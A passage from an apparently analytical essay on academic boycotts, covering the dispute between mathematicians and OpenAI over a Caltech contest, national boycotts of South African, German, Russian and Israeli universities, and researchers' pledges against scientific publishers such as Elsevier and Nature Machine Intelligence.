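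The letter was a petition, not a boycott, because the signatories did not pledge to withhold anything. But they warned that taking part in an event so closely associated with Anthropic and OpenAI might harm participants' reputations. When professors who may later decide whom to admit or hire give such a warning, it can work like a threat even if they mean it kindly, and here it would have put pressure on the undergraduates rather than the companies.

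The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (2026), dates the letter to Wednesday 9 September. The next day Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, announced that the company would no longer sponsor the contest. He wrote that OpenAI had considered "concerns raised by members of the mathematics community" and wanted to engage with mathematicians more (McKay, 2026, *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'*). The organisers replied to the letter the same day. They wrote that they had not wanted to cause such a dispute, and defended events like theirs as a way to keep young people enthusiastic about mathematics.

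The signatories had asked the students to cancel, but the concession came instead from OpenAI, a sponsor of which they had demanded nothing. Roberts's explanation is good evidence that criticism from mathematicians caused the withdrawal, but it does not single out this letter, and OpenAI was also involved in a larger dispute. On Tuesday of that week, the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had been working on the same problem, suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from his conversations with its chatbot. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that it could not rule out that anonymised data from mathematicians' use of its products had helped to improve its models.

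Chu and colleagues criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both had promised credits, but on 11 September McKay found Anthropic still listed as a top sponsor. The letter alone cannot explain why only OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI had just damaged its standing with mathematicians, while Levent Alpöge, one of the people questioning its conduct over Navier–Stokes, worked for Anthropic. The difference fits King's finding that companies are more likely to concede to boycotters when their reputations have recently declined, although a comparison of two companies can't establish much.

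OpenAI's departure may not have endangered the contest, since the organisers had begun planning it without the company and with about half as many credits. They also found a new partner. Learning Curve's episode notes, which cite an article of 20 November, link to a site for the "Caltech x SAIR Mathathon", hosted by the SAIR Foundation, and do not mention a cancellation. However, the joint name does not show whether SAIR paid for the missing credits or whether the teams met on 30 October.

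The withdrawal from the student contest had no visible effect on OpenAI's mathematical research. In early October, less than a month later, the company released a large collection of new proofs, including one of the generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Chu and colleagues had objected to this kind of race to announce results.

OpenAI also spent money to improve relations. In mid-October it pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation (Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026), and it set up an advisory group on mathematics and AI. These steps resemble Burger King's publicity campaign, although the advisory group could do more if OpenAI let its members influence how the company chooses problems or credits earlier work. The donation did not win over the Association for Human Mathematics, which told Euronews,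 "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

### Mathematicians who refuse to help

The association goes further than Chu and colleagues did, because its members have promised not to help commercial AI companies. The promise has no conditions for ending it, so it would still apply even if OpenAI stopped announcing proofs on social media, paid mathematicians to check its results and credited everyone whose work it used.

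Mathematicians' curiosity also makes the refusal harder to sustain. OpenAI's October collection included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These hypothetical solutions to certain equations would have contradicted what number theorists expect about prime numbers. By 5 November, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, mathematicians were competing to produce the shortest and simplest version of the proof. Ben Green of Oxford reformulated it through conversations with OpenAI's model Astra. Others refined his version with Astra and one of Anthropic's models, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, shortened it to three pages.

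Chu and colleagues had complained that AI companies left mathematicians to verify and explain each new result. The mathematicians in Quanta Magazine's account did this work eagerly. They weren't necessarily breaking any promise, since nothing suggests that they belonged to the association, and simplifying a published proof is not the same as working for the company that found it. But they made OpenAI's result easier to understand and therefore more valuable. If enough people do this work for pleasure, the company loses little when a thousand others decline.

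Andrew Granville, a number theorist in Montreal, had spent decades trying to prove the same result. He told Quanta Magazine that seeing the proof was "quite emotional." A mathematician like him would give up far more by staying away from such a result than an AI professor gives up by cancelling a visit to KAIST. Researchers find a boycott harder to join when the target's work interests them more, which is a particular problem when the target leads its field.

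### Cheap demands and dependent targets

Only the KAIST dispute concerned dangerous research, and it is also the one where outsiders can see the least about what happened to the work. The change at NeurIPS is easy to confirm, but it opened a conference to more researchers and did not restrain research. OpenAI's withdrawal is just as easy to confirm, but it affected who paid for a student contest. None of these cases shows an institution abandoning a project it demonstrably wanted to pursue.

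A harder demand would have been a better test. Walsh and colleagues could have required KAIST to end its partnership with Hanwha, in which case the university would have lost a sponsor and perhaps the whole centre. CAST could have insisted that NeurIPS admit papers from every organisation on the Treasury's list, even though the organisers believed this would break US law. Mathematicians could have demanded that OpenAI stop using famous problems to promote its models. Nobody knows what would have happened, but the record of economic sanctions suggests that such demands would have been less likely to succeed.

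The concessions also came so quickly that free-riding was barely tested. Walsh's signatories kept up their refusal for less than a week, and the NeurIPS organisers gave way within hours of the start of CAST's boycott.

These are also the disputes that made the news. A group of researchers who refused to work with an AI laboratory, got no reply and gradually resumed working with it would probably attract little coverage. The run of quick concessions therefore doesn't show how often boycotts succeed, and it may make public refusal look more effective than it usually is.

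How much each target gave up roughly matched how much it depended on the people objecting. NeurIPS, like any conference, consists largely of other people's papers, reviews and attendance, and it reversed its rule completely. KAIST, which Walsh called "the MIT of Korea", had its own staff and a corporate partner, but a university with such ambitions needs the respect of researchers abroad, and it gave a promise. OpenAI wanted mathematicians' approval and could use their help in checking and explaining its results, but it could produce proofs without them. It gave up a sponsorship, offered money and kept publishing.

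## What did cutting off whole university systems achieve, and who paid?

The boycotts over AI ended before anyone had lost much. Academics and governments have boycotted the universities of whole countries for years at a time: South Africa under apartheid, Germany and its wartime allies after 1918, Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Israel, particularly since October 2023. These boycotts lasted long enough for researchers to measure the harm. It is much harder to measure what they achieved, because the targeted governments usually faced stronger pressures at the same time.

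### South Africa

South Africa's National Party came to power in 1948 and introduced apartheid, which divided people into four racial groups and put the rights of the white minority first. In the late 1950s it passed laws that effectively barred Black students from white universities. It set up separate institutions for them and spent far less per student there.

Georgiou recounts in *Universities, Solidarity, and International Boycotts* that the boycott took more than two decades to gather strength. In the 1960s Black academics and a minority of their white colleagues asked foreign scholars to stay away, and from 1962 the United Nations passed resolutions urging sanctions. After a burst of activity in the mid-1960s, most foreign academics ignored the call. The UN asked specifically for a partial academic boycott in 1980, and the European Community and the Commonwealth governments backed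 similar measures in 1985. Large numbers of people began to observe the boycott only in the late 1980s.

Lancaster and Haricombe, in *The Academic Boycott of South Africa*, list eight forms the boycott took, including refusals to recognise South African degrees or examine South African theses. Japan, India, Finland and the Soviet Union routinely denied visas to South Africans. To deter free-riding, Trinity College Dublin threatened to censure or dismiss staff who collaborated with South Africans.

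By the late 1980s the African National Congress, the main liberation movement, and a new non-racial union of university staff associations wanted a selective boycott, in which foreign academics would shun organisations that practised apartheid and support those that opposed it. Unlike a boycott of every university, this one let a university escape by opposing apartheid. But somebody had to judge each university's politics, which supporters of a full boycott thought impractical. Opponents of all boycotts objected that politics should not decide who may speak at a conference or publish a paper. The AAUP later described the selective boycott as a political test for taking part in academic life.

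In 1990–91 Lancaster and Haricombe mailed questionnaires about the boycott's effects to a random sample of 900 South African academics at 21 universities, divided equally between the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. They got 513 back, a response rate of 57%, and interviewed 42 academics in person. About 57% of those who replied had felt some effect of the boycott. The table gives the most common effects.

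| Effect | Academics who reported it | Share of the 513 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign scholars refused to visit | 155 | 30% |
| Books and other information were hard to get | 153 | 30% |
| Conferences abroad turned them away | 76 | 15% |
| Foreign scholars were reluctant to collaborate | 48 | 9% |
| Foreign publishers rejected their manuscripts | 31 | 6% |

Scholars in the humanities and arts reported effects most often, but scientists were the most likely to call them severe. Staff at the English-language universities noticed the boycott most, followed by staff at the Afrikaans universities. Staff at the mostly Black universities noticed it least, probably because they had the fewest foreign contacts to lose. The boycott therefore affected the universities with the most ties abroad most, whatever their staff thought of apartheid.

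Most of the academics called the boycott an irritation. Several American publishers stopped supplying South Africa and some foreign libraries refused to send photocopies, so South African librarians ordered through intermediaries in less hostile countries, which took longer and cost more. Musiker, a former university librarian in Johannesburg who reviewed the full survey, names only one serious gap, the American dissertations that University Microfilms had stopped selling to South Africa. In his view, economic sanctions did more damage to libraries than the boycott did, because they drove down the rand and book budgets bought less.

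The survey probably misses some of the harm. Some scholars had no refusals to report because they expected to be refused and had stopped applying to foreign conferences or submitting to certain journals. Others could not tell whether the boycott had harmed them. An editor can reject a paper for political reasons without saying so, and some scientists wondered why so many of the antibodies they ordered from abroad arrived inactive. Many felt isolated, which seems to have made colleagues at home quarrel more rather than cooperate better.

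Lancaster and Haricombe conclude from these mild effects that the boycott was more a symbolic gesture than an effective way to bring about change. The survey can't fully support that, because it measured what academics lost, not what ministers thought. A boycott that merely irritated professors might still have added to the white minority's sense of isolation, though evidence that it did is hard to find.

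Georgiou summarises a later study by Stefanie Baumert and Jan Botha of Stellenbosch University, where several apartheid-era prime ministers had studied. It also gives reason not to rely on memory. Academics who had worked there told Baumert they had felt cut off, but when questioned further, they described continuing to collaborate with foreigners. The share of foreign students grew slightly, although fewer came from Western Europe after 1985. The university also spent more on research trips and visits by foreign academics. In the model's terms, it paid to raise s, the fraction of lost collaboration it could replace.

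The government began talks with the ANC in 1987, released Nelson Mandela in 1990, repealed the apartheid laws in 1991 and lost a fully democratic election in 1994. The academic boycott was at its strongest during the first of these steps, but the government was also under pressure from trade sanctions, exclusion from international sport and revolt at home. Georgiou doubts that anyone could ever isolate the academic boycott's effect. He suggests that it could plausibly have weakened research and so added to the economic strain that pushed the government to negotiate. The survey suggests that any such effect was small, because if most academics carried on with their work, lost research can't have cost the economy very much. Pape credits sanctions only where no other explanation is more credible, and by that standard the academic boycott would get no credit.

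### Germany and its allies after 1918

German scientists had been more directly involved in what their boycotters condemned than most South African academics had. During the First World War, Fritz Haber developed poison gases with a team that included seven future Nobel laureates. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals published a manifesto defending their army's actions in Belgium, where it had killed civilians and destroyed the university library at Leuven. But prominent chemists in France and the United States also worked for the war effort, so the complaint about weapons could have applied to both sides.

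Just before the First World War ended, scientists from the Allied countries declared that they would have no personal relations with enemy scientists until the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire) could rejoin "the concert of civilized nations". This condition included nothing that a German chemist could do to meet it, and it left the Allies to decide when a country had become civilised again. The Allies founded the International Research Council, which kept scientists from the defeated countries out of Allied associations and most meetings. Conference organisers excluded Germans from every international congress in 1919, about 85% of congresses in 1920, and about half in 1925.

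Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured how the separation affected research. They collected papers and their references from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930, and used directories of the world's university professors to identify each author's country. After 1914, the share of references to recent work from the opposing camp fell by 22 percentage points, or about 85%, relative to recent work from the author's own country. References to the other side's prewar papers did not fall disproportionately. If scientists had been snubbing their enemies, they would presumably have stopped citing the old papers too, so most of them probably didn't know about the new ones.

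Iaria and colleagues estimated the effect on output by comparing fields that had relied on the opposing camp's best work, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on work from home, such as American biology. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. General wartime disruption cannot easily explain the gap, since both groups lived in the same country. The result held when the researchers left out chemists, who did most of the weapons work. Scientists in the more dependent fields did less research that led to Nobel nominations and coined fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The more productive half of scientists lost five to 15 times as much output as the less productive half.

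All these figures compare the years before and after 1914, so they include the effects of the war as well as the boycott. The boycott alone probably had a smaller effect. Before the war, a German chemistry journal took 26 days to reach Harvard's library. It took about 500 days in 1917 and about 100 between 1921 and 1923. By 1927, after the boycott had ended, it arrived almost as quickly as before the war.

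The American biochemists were on the side that organised the boycott. Germany had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war, and the boycott was most damaging to those participants who had learned the most from German research.

Exempting individuals from a boycott does little good if they refuse special treatment. Physicists made an exception for Albert Einstein, then a professor in Berlin, and invited him to the prestigious Solvay conferences of 1921 and 1924. He turned down the second invitation because the organisers had invited none of his German colleagues.

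The Allies softened, and in June 1926 the council invited the defeated countries to join. The German academies declined, although German mathematicians sent 106 delegates to their international congress two years later, after sending none to the previous two congresses. The boycott had succeeded as a punishment, because it deprived German scientists of contact that they valued. But the Allies had not required them to do anything to end it, so its length depended on how long the Allies stayed angry.

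### Russia since 2022

Governments and companies made most of the cuts in academic ties with Russia after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Orlova (2026), in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026*, lists the main steps. In March the European Union stopped signing contracts with Russian organisations under Horizon Europe, its main research programme, and in April it removed Russian state bodies from existing projects. In June the White House halted federal agencies' cooperation with state-funded Russian institutes. About 15 academic publishers stopped selling to Russian institutions, which by one Russian estimate lost access to 97.5% of the world's subscription research. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, ended its remaining cooperation with Russia in November 2024.

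Some institutions went further than the law required. Two Berlin universities cut their Russian ties voluntarily, according to Orlova. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) reports that DESY, a German physics laboratory, banned its scientists from publishing jointly with sanctioned institutions and from attending conferences where those institutions' scientists were present. Journal editors, however, largely rejected Ukrainian scientists' calls to stop accepting Russian manuscripts, according to a report cited in Times Higher Education's *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?*

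The share of the world's conference papers with a Russia-based author fell by 40% in 2022, according to Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites*. Researchers writing for LSE (2024) found that Russia was publishing fewer papers with foreign co-authors, but also fewer papers altogether, so the proportion with foreign co-authors had changed little.

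Changes in who the foreign co-authors were explain part of this. In *Frontlines and faultlines*, Ding (2026) followed scholars who stayed in Russia. Western and northern European countries accounted for 41% of their collaborations with their main partner countries in 2013, 35% in 2021 and 30% in 2023. The share was already falling by about 0.7 percentage points a year before the full-scale invasion, and fell by 2.5 points a year afterwards. From 2013 to 2023, the share for East and South-East Asia, mainly China, rose from 5% to 13%. Ding's data end in 2023, when journals were still publishing work that predated the invasion, and he warns against treating the results as proof of causation.

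In more recent European data, the damage depended on the field. *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010–2024* (Hladchenko, 2026) covers nine western and northern European countries. After 2022, their joint work with Russia in physics and astronomy fell in papers with authors from three or more countries, the kind that large shared facilities produce, while their joint work in medicine rose. Doctors may be able to keep exchanging drafts by email without the agreement between institutions that physicists need to use a particle accelerator.

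Research ties between Russia and some of its closer neighbours even appear to have strengthened. *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026) compares how often countries publish together with how often their total output would predict. Among the 13 countries that have joined the EU since 2004, two-country papers with Russia reached twice the expected level. This result appears in only one of the paper's two databases, and the ratio can rise while the number of joint papers falls if Russia's other collaborations shrink faster.

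*The academic cost of international conflict* (Sánchez Bachiller, 2025), the most careful attempt to isolate cause and effect, compares later citations of papers published before 2022 by economists in Russia with those of other papers in the same journal issues. After the invasion, the Russian papers received 6% fewer citations than they otherwise would have, a loss close to what researchers suffer after a retraction. Most of the missing citations were from other economists in Russia rather than foreigners. Economists in Russia were publishing 9.4% fewer journal articles than comparable economists elsewhere, especially in English, and so had fewer chances to cite one another. Their total output, including unpublished papers, had not fallen.

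Sánchez Bachiller infers that Russian economists found it harder to publish in international journals. Some editors may have turned them away, since at least one chemistry journal openly rejected manuscripts from Russian institutions. Some economists may also have stopped submitting, as some South Africans did. Publication counts cannot separate these two explanations, which matters for judging a boycott because only the first involves a decision by foreign academics.

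Some fields in Russia lost more than others. Orlova argues that the natural sciences escaped lasting damage because the state gave them priority and China supplied equipment, contracts and partners. The social sciences and humanities had relied more on exchange with the West. By 2023–24, leading Russian universities had closed or suspended more than 90% of their dual degrees with Western European and American universities, mostly in economics, law and international relations. Orlova may be too confident about the natural sciences, since her evidence is mainly a list of new agreements and programmes. Ding found that output fell in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science among scholars who stayed. However, his trends cover several years before the invasion, so sanctions since 2022 can explain only part of them.

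The people who lost most were often the least likely to support the war. In *Between Repression and Boycotts*, Dubrovsky (2025) reports that three-quarters of 1,967 Russian scientists in a recent survey had felt the effects of academic boycotts. The survey covered only productive researchers who published internationally, so the figure doesn't apply to Russian academics in general. Dubrovsky argues that these researchers are also the most liberal, while a professor who has never published abroad has nothing to lose from a boycott. He adds that in an independent poll in spring 2022, scientists were more critical of the war than any other profession.

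Ding counted more than 5,500 scholars who left Russia and published from abroad in 2023 alone. In most host countries, they became less likely to be first or last author of a paper, the positions that usually go to whoever did most of the work or led the team. Sánchez Bachiller found that leaving Russia seemed to ease economists' publishing problems, but only after a delay.

Ukrainian researchers had suffered far more from the war itself. Ding estimates that the number publishing from within Ukraine fell by 13,000 between 2021 and 2023. According to Dubrovsky, some supporters of the boycott felt that those losses justified a response in kind, whether or not it stopped the war. Others thought that sanctions would push Russians to end it. Orlova's account gives little support to that hope. She describes how the Russian state used the break with the West to bring universities under closer control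 and turn them towards military needs. In 2025 it began requiring approval from the FSB, the security service, for some joint work with foreigners.

The boycott was also meant to deny Russia useful research, which it could do without anyone making a concession. It may have done better at this, since Orlova thinks the turn to Asia has only partly met Russia's technological needs. Nobody has yet estimated how much of the shortfall comes from lost academic contact and how much from trade sanctions on equipment.

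### Israel since 2023

Palestinian academics and associations have called for a boycott of Israeli universities since 2004. In their call, which the AAUP reprints, they present the boycott as part of a struggle to end what they describe as Israel's "occupation, colonization, and system of apartheid". In 2005 a British lecturers' union voted to boycott Haifa and Bar-Ilan universities, then reversed the decision within a month. Support for a boycott grew quickly after the Hamas attacks of October 2023 and during Israel's war in Gaza.

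Most counts of boycott cases come from VERA, the association of Israel's university heads, which collects reports from researchers. Emmanuel Nahshon, who leads its campaign against boycotts, told Science|Business in 2025 that the total had risen from 200–300 to more than 1,000 within a year. A case could be anything from a rejected article to a university cutting all ties. TRT World later wrote that 1,000 European universities had imposed full boycotts, apparently confusing cases with universities. A spokeswoman for the boycott campaign had counted at least 60 universities worldwide that had suspended ties or sold certain investments.

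VERA wants governments to act against boycotts, so it has a reason to count generously. Investigate Europe's *Inside the Israeli campaign to derail European university boycotts* describes VERA as a leader of that effort. Boycott supporters also have a reason to repeat high figures, because these suggest momentum. Publication data are a better guide, though they can't show why two people stopped working together.

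Science|Business found that the share of Israeli preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) with a co-author in Spain fell from 9.2% in 2024 to 5.9% in 2025. For South Africa the share fell from 3.4% to 1%, and for Germany, whose university heads strongly opposed a boycott, from 16% to 12.7%. The largest falls were in countries whose governments had criticised the war most, which suggests politics played some part. But flights had stopped and Israeli researchers were serving in the army, so collaboration would probably have fallen anyway. Collaboration with the United States barely changed. Many American states have laws against boycotts, and in May 2025 the National Science Foundation made its grants conditional on not boycotting Israel.

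Wider measures show much less damage. *The Academic Boycott of Israel* (Golany, Carmi and colleagues, 2026) compares Israel with similar small, research-intensive countries. Israeli publications grew by 5% between 2020 and 2025, compared with an average of 10% in Belgium, Denmark and Sweden. The share of Israeli papers with foreign co-authors fell slightly in 2025, while the share in the other countries kept rising. Grants from the European Research Council, which funds individual scientists across Europe, followed a similar trend in Israel and elsewhere. Golany and colleagues found no evidence of significant damage. They work for an institute that set up a task force to counter the boycott, which gave them reason to look hard for harm, but they may also have wanted to show that Israeli science was resilient.

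Journal articles appear long after the work behind them begins, so the full effect may not yet be visible. The Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Report on the State of the Sciences in Israel, 2025* (2025) predicts that the harm from the war and the boycott will last for years. It reports that Israelis had less success than usual in the 2025 round of European grants for early-career scientists, but does not establish whether this was a single bad year. If the decline continues, junior researchers will be among those hurt most. None of these studies separates the effects of the boycott from those of the war.

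The ceasefire in Gaza did not end the refusals. VERA's *The Academic Boycott* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, reports a moderate rise in new cases and no decline in existing ones. This fits the original Palestinian call, which demanded an end to the occupation and not just to a war. It is also hard for targets to predict when a boycott will end, because many academics who stopped answering emails from Israeli colleagues never stated a condition. Those colleagues can't know whether a ceasefire, a change of government or anything else would restore contact.

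### Can a boycott spare individuals?

The AAUP opposed all academic boycotts in 2006 because they interfere directly with the exchange of ideas. An economic boycott may also hurt scholars, but it pressures a regime through its income, while an academic boycott cuts contact with teachers and researchers, some of whom might otherwise help change the policy in question. The Palestinian boycott call tried to address this by exempting Israeli academics who opposed their state's policies. The AAUP thought this was worse than having no exemption, because it made a scholar's rights depend on holding the correct opinions.

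Omar Barghouti and Lisa Taraki, who defended the call, argued that a struggle for freedom may temporarily restrict a smaller freedom that only some people enjoy. The AAUP replied that this assumes a boycott is the best way to win the larger freedom. The disagreement is therefore partly about evidence, and the evidence from South Africa does not clearly favour either side. Yngve Nordkvelle, a Norwegian education scholar whom Georgiou quotes, thought that South African science served an unjust state, so treating its institutions as normal partners would help to keep the injustice going. His argument does not depend on the boycott succeeding.

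Boycotters who reject both a political test and the punishment of dissidents usually answer that they target institutions, not individuals. The AAUP has drawn a similar line since 2024, when it dropped its blanket opposition to academic boycotts. The distinction is clear in principle, since a university can end an exchange agreement with another university while its professors keep writing to friends there.

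In practice, boycotts aimed at institutions have often affected individuals. In VERA's figures, republished by BRICUP (2026), a British group that supports the boycott, 57% of the Israeli cases affected individual researchers, mainly by excluding them from international research groups, and only 22% were boycotts between institutions. The ban at DESY formally applied to sanctioned Russian institutions, but it prevented individual physicists from publishing with their co-authors. Most academic collaboration is between individuals, so a researcher who wants to join a boycott can usually do so only by refusing to work with another person.

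Some activists don't accept the distinction. In December 2018 a conference on reconciliation at Stellenbosch was due to include a session by Israeli scholars on whether people can empathise with an enemy's account of a conflict. Africa Is Country's *Is the academic boycott of Israel a violation of academic freedom?* describes how the organisers replaced it with a session in favour of the boycott after South African activists objected. As in Russia, the people excluded were unusually interested in talking to the other side. The activists saw Israeli universities as part of the state, and a boycott that included individual Israelis as a natural extension of the one against apartheid. One of the excluded scholars called the exclusion discrimination by nationality. The conference chair said she accepted the right to boycott but thought her conference was the wrong place for it.

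According to Dubrovsky's summary, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's alternatives to a general boycott include public condemnation, protest campaigns, protests at lectures by people who have violated academic freedom, and help for persecuted scholars. In the model, these would keep much of R, the damage to reputation, while reducing p, the share of collaboration withdrawn, to nearly zero. King found that boycotts of companies get most of their influence from reputation, so Nussbaum's approach might preserve a good part of the pressure with much less collateral harm. But condemnation requires little sacrifice from the people who issue it, so a government may take it less seriously.

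### Governments decided, universities paid

In these four cases, universities and their staff bore most of the harm from the boycott (D in the model) but could not end it. Governments could end it, but they gained the value of the contested policy (G) and could disregard lost co-authors and cancelled invitations.

White universities in South Africa ran their own affairs with considerable independence, but they could not give Black citizens the vote. Russian rectors have even less room to act. By Orlova's count, the authorities have brought criminal or administrative cases against 29 rectors and are holding at least 40 scientists. Security officers still press people who signed an anti-war letter in February 2022 to withdraw their names. Several dozen rectors signed a letter supporting the war, but Dubrovsky points out that nobody had elected them to speak for their staff.

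Israel's university heads are freer to address their government, and the boycott has given them a reason to. Nearly a quarter of the cases VERA recorded in the latest period concerned Horizon Europe, up from about a tenth six months earlier, and VERA fears the EU will exclude Israel from the next programme, which starts in 2028. In its report, VERA tells Israeli decision-makers that policies in the West Bank, proposals for a death penalty for terrorists and ministers' statements supporting violence against Palestinians have all made Europeans more critical. It asks the government to protect Israel's place in the programme and improve European attitudes, but does not ask it to change those policies.

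## Why do scientists' pledges to refuse often fail to hold?

A boycott hurts its target only while people keep refusing. Scientists have made bigger and longer pledges than those in the KAIST and NeurIPS disputes. Tens of thousands pledged to boycott scientific publishers, and several thousand pledged to take no money from an American missile defence programme. Some broke their pledges, but even those who kept them often achieved little, because other people were glad to take their place.

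The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins something that all its members enjoy, such as cheaper journals, even members who did nothing to win it benefit. In a large group, one member's effort also makes almost no difference to the result. A self-interested member therefore leaves the effort to others. Since everyone can reason this way, the group may win nothing even when all its members want the same thing. Olson thought small groups could sometimes escape the problem, but large ones needed either compulsion or a separate reward for contributors only. Trinity College Dublin used compulsion when it threatened to dismiss staff who collaborated with South Africans.

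For a single researcher, let k be the cost of refusing, which might be a lost grant or a weaker publication list. Let b be what she would gain if the target gave way, and t the chance that her own refusal tips the decision. Refusing may also bring her something directly, such as a clear conscience or the respect of colleagues, and m stands for that. She refuses if

tb + m > k

Suppose a researcher values the target's surrender (b) at 100 times what she loses by refusing (k), but her chance of tipping the decision (t) is one in 1,000. Then tb is only a tenth of k, and m has to make up the rest. The argument is weaker for people who count everyone's gain and not just their own. A researcher who believes that an AI project endangers millions of lives could reasonably refuse even if t were tiny.

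Some researchers who keep collaborating would refuse if enough of their colleagues did, because m depends on how many others refuse. A lone refuser looks eccentric and is easy to punish, while someone who refuses along with half her department may be admired for it. These researchers lack assurance that others will act. For other researchers, k is greater than m however many colleagues refuse, so they gain by collaborating. An organiser can win over the first group by showing them that enough colleagues will refuse too. The second group needs a reward, a penalty or an easier way to refuse. Unfortunately, both groups behave in the same way until somebody offers that assurance.

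### Three boycotts of publishers

Harold Varmus, Patrick Brown and Michael Eisen, three American biomedical researchers, began circulating an open letter in 2000 under the name Public Library of Science (PLOS). The signatories promised that from 1 September 2001 they would publish in, review and edit for, and subscribe to only journals that made their articles free online within six months (C&RL News, *Public access to scientific information*). *PLoS plans to publish its own journals* (Hagan 2001) reported that 27,095 people had signed by 5 September. The total eventually reached nearly 34,000, according to the organisation's own *Early history*.

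This conditional boycott had a good exit rule, because any journal could escape without waiting for the rest of the industry, and anyone could check online whether it had. But when the deadline came, most journals had not met the condition. A biologist who kept the promise would have had almost nowhere to publish, which made k very large, especially for someone looking for a first permanent job. According to Knight (2001), the organisers admitted that too few journals had complied for the boycott to take full effect, and suggested that supporters could if necessary publish in the journals that came closest to meeting the condition.

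Russo writes in *New Adventures in Science Publishing* that publishers cooperated to varying degrees. The education writer Stephen Downes cited a news article in which the boycott seemed to have changed researchers' behavior little, though this was an impression rather than a count. The Public Library of Science wrote to its signatories asking them to support the free journals it was launching, which Downes points out the founders had planned all along. The journals were also a sensible response to the problem, because a biologist who can publish in a respectable free journal gives up much less by avoiding the others.

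The 2012 boycott of Elsevier, a large Dutch publisher, left better evidence because the campaign's website listed signatories' names and fields, so other people could look up what they did next. A blog post by the mathematician Timothy Gowers prompted the boycott. By 9 February, 4,760 scholars had joined, only a fifth of them mathematicians, according to Baez (2012), in *The Cost of Knowledge*, and the number later rose to nearly 16,000. They objected to Elsevier's prices, its sale of journals in large bundles, and its support for a bill to restrict free access to research. Signatories could promise not to publish in Elsevier's journals, not to referee for them, or not to do editorial work, and more than 80% promised not to publish.

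Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, looked for everything that about 500 signatories in chemistry and about 500 in psychology had published since promising not to publish with Elsevier.

| What the signatories had done about four years later | Share |
|---|---|
| Published at least once with Elsevier | 23% |
| Published only elsewhere | 37% |
| Published nothing that the researchers could find | 19% |
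| Could not be identified | 21% |

Of the signatories who had published anything, 38% had broken their promise not to publish with Elsevier. Among all signatories, including those who had published nothing, the share was 29% in chemistry and 17% in psychology.

Some of these breaches were less deliberate than they look. A junior co-author may have no say in where a paper goes, and the signatories were neither first nor last author in 46% of cases in psychology and 65% in chemistry. Other signatories may not have known that Elsevier owned Cell Press, which publishes *Cell* and *Neuron*. But Heyman and colleagues could not detect papers that Elsevier's journals had rejected or signatories who kept refereeing, and they gave signatories the benefit of the doubt when a paper's submission date was missing.

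The 38% figure may make the pledge look weaker than it was, because the study did not compare signatories with similar researchers who had never signed. Suppose Elsevier published a quarter of the papers in a field, and a chemist who ignored the pledge published six papers in four years, choosing journals without regard to the publisher. The chance that at least one would be in an Elsevier journal is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%. If those made-up figures are roughly right, many signatories did change where they published. The 38% also includes both people who slipped once and people who forgot the pledge entirely.

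Even if every signatory had kept the promise, the boycott might not have been enough to change Elsevier. Heyman and colleagues estimate that if the pattern held in other fields, about 5,000 researchers were clearly keeping the promise not to publish, which they call "a drop in the ocean" beside the world's scientists. They also use Olson's terms to describe a signatory's temptation to let everyone else force Elsevier to change while her own career benefits from its best-known journals.

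Elsevier did withdraw its support for the bill in 2012, and Heyman and colleagues credit the bad publicity. Investors were not very worried. In *The battle against Elsevier gains momentum*, Aaronson mentions a report in which an investment firm said the boycott had lowered the share price of Elsevier's parent company and presented the drop as a chance to buy before the price recovered. The boycott mostly put pressure on Elsevier's reputation, and that kind of pressure comes early.

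The third boycott required much less of its signatories. Springer Nature planned to launch a subscription journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, in January 2019, in a field where nearly every outlet was free to read. When Times Higher Education published *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018), more than 2,500 researchers had promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. The number had reached about 3,000 by 15 May, according to a report quoted in Price's *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal* (2018). Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, signed, according to the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. The signatories already had good places to publish, so k was close to zero for most of them.

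The journal launched on schedule anyway and soon became one of the most cited in its field. Free-riding can't explain much of this, because the journal could have found enough papers even if every signatory had kept the promise. Its editors had responded to the boycott by saying that they could "co-exist" with free journals and would connect different disciplines, according to The Next Web's *Here’s why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018). Chemists and doctors who use machine learning had probably never heard of the petition and would be glad to publish under the Nature name. The signatories had also ruled out both subscriptions and author fees, the two main ways a commercial journal earns money, so the publisher could offer them almost nothing short of making the journal free to read and publish in.

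Much smaller groups have held together better. In 2001 the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned together to support a free rival, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Thomas Dietterich, the contact for the 2018 petition, was one of the 40 people who signed the announcement, according to Techdirt. The editors of Elsevier's linguistics journal *Lingua* also resigned together in 2015 and started *Glossa*. Olson would have expected this, because forty editors know one another, everyone can see who stayed behind, and each editor makes a noticeable difference. Resigning together also meant that nobody had to risk going first, and the editors had another journal to join.

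### The missile defence pledge

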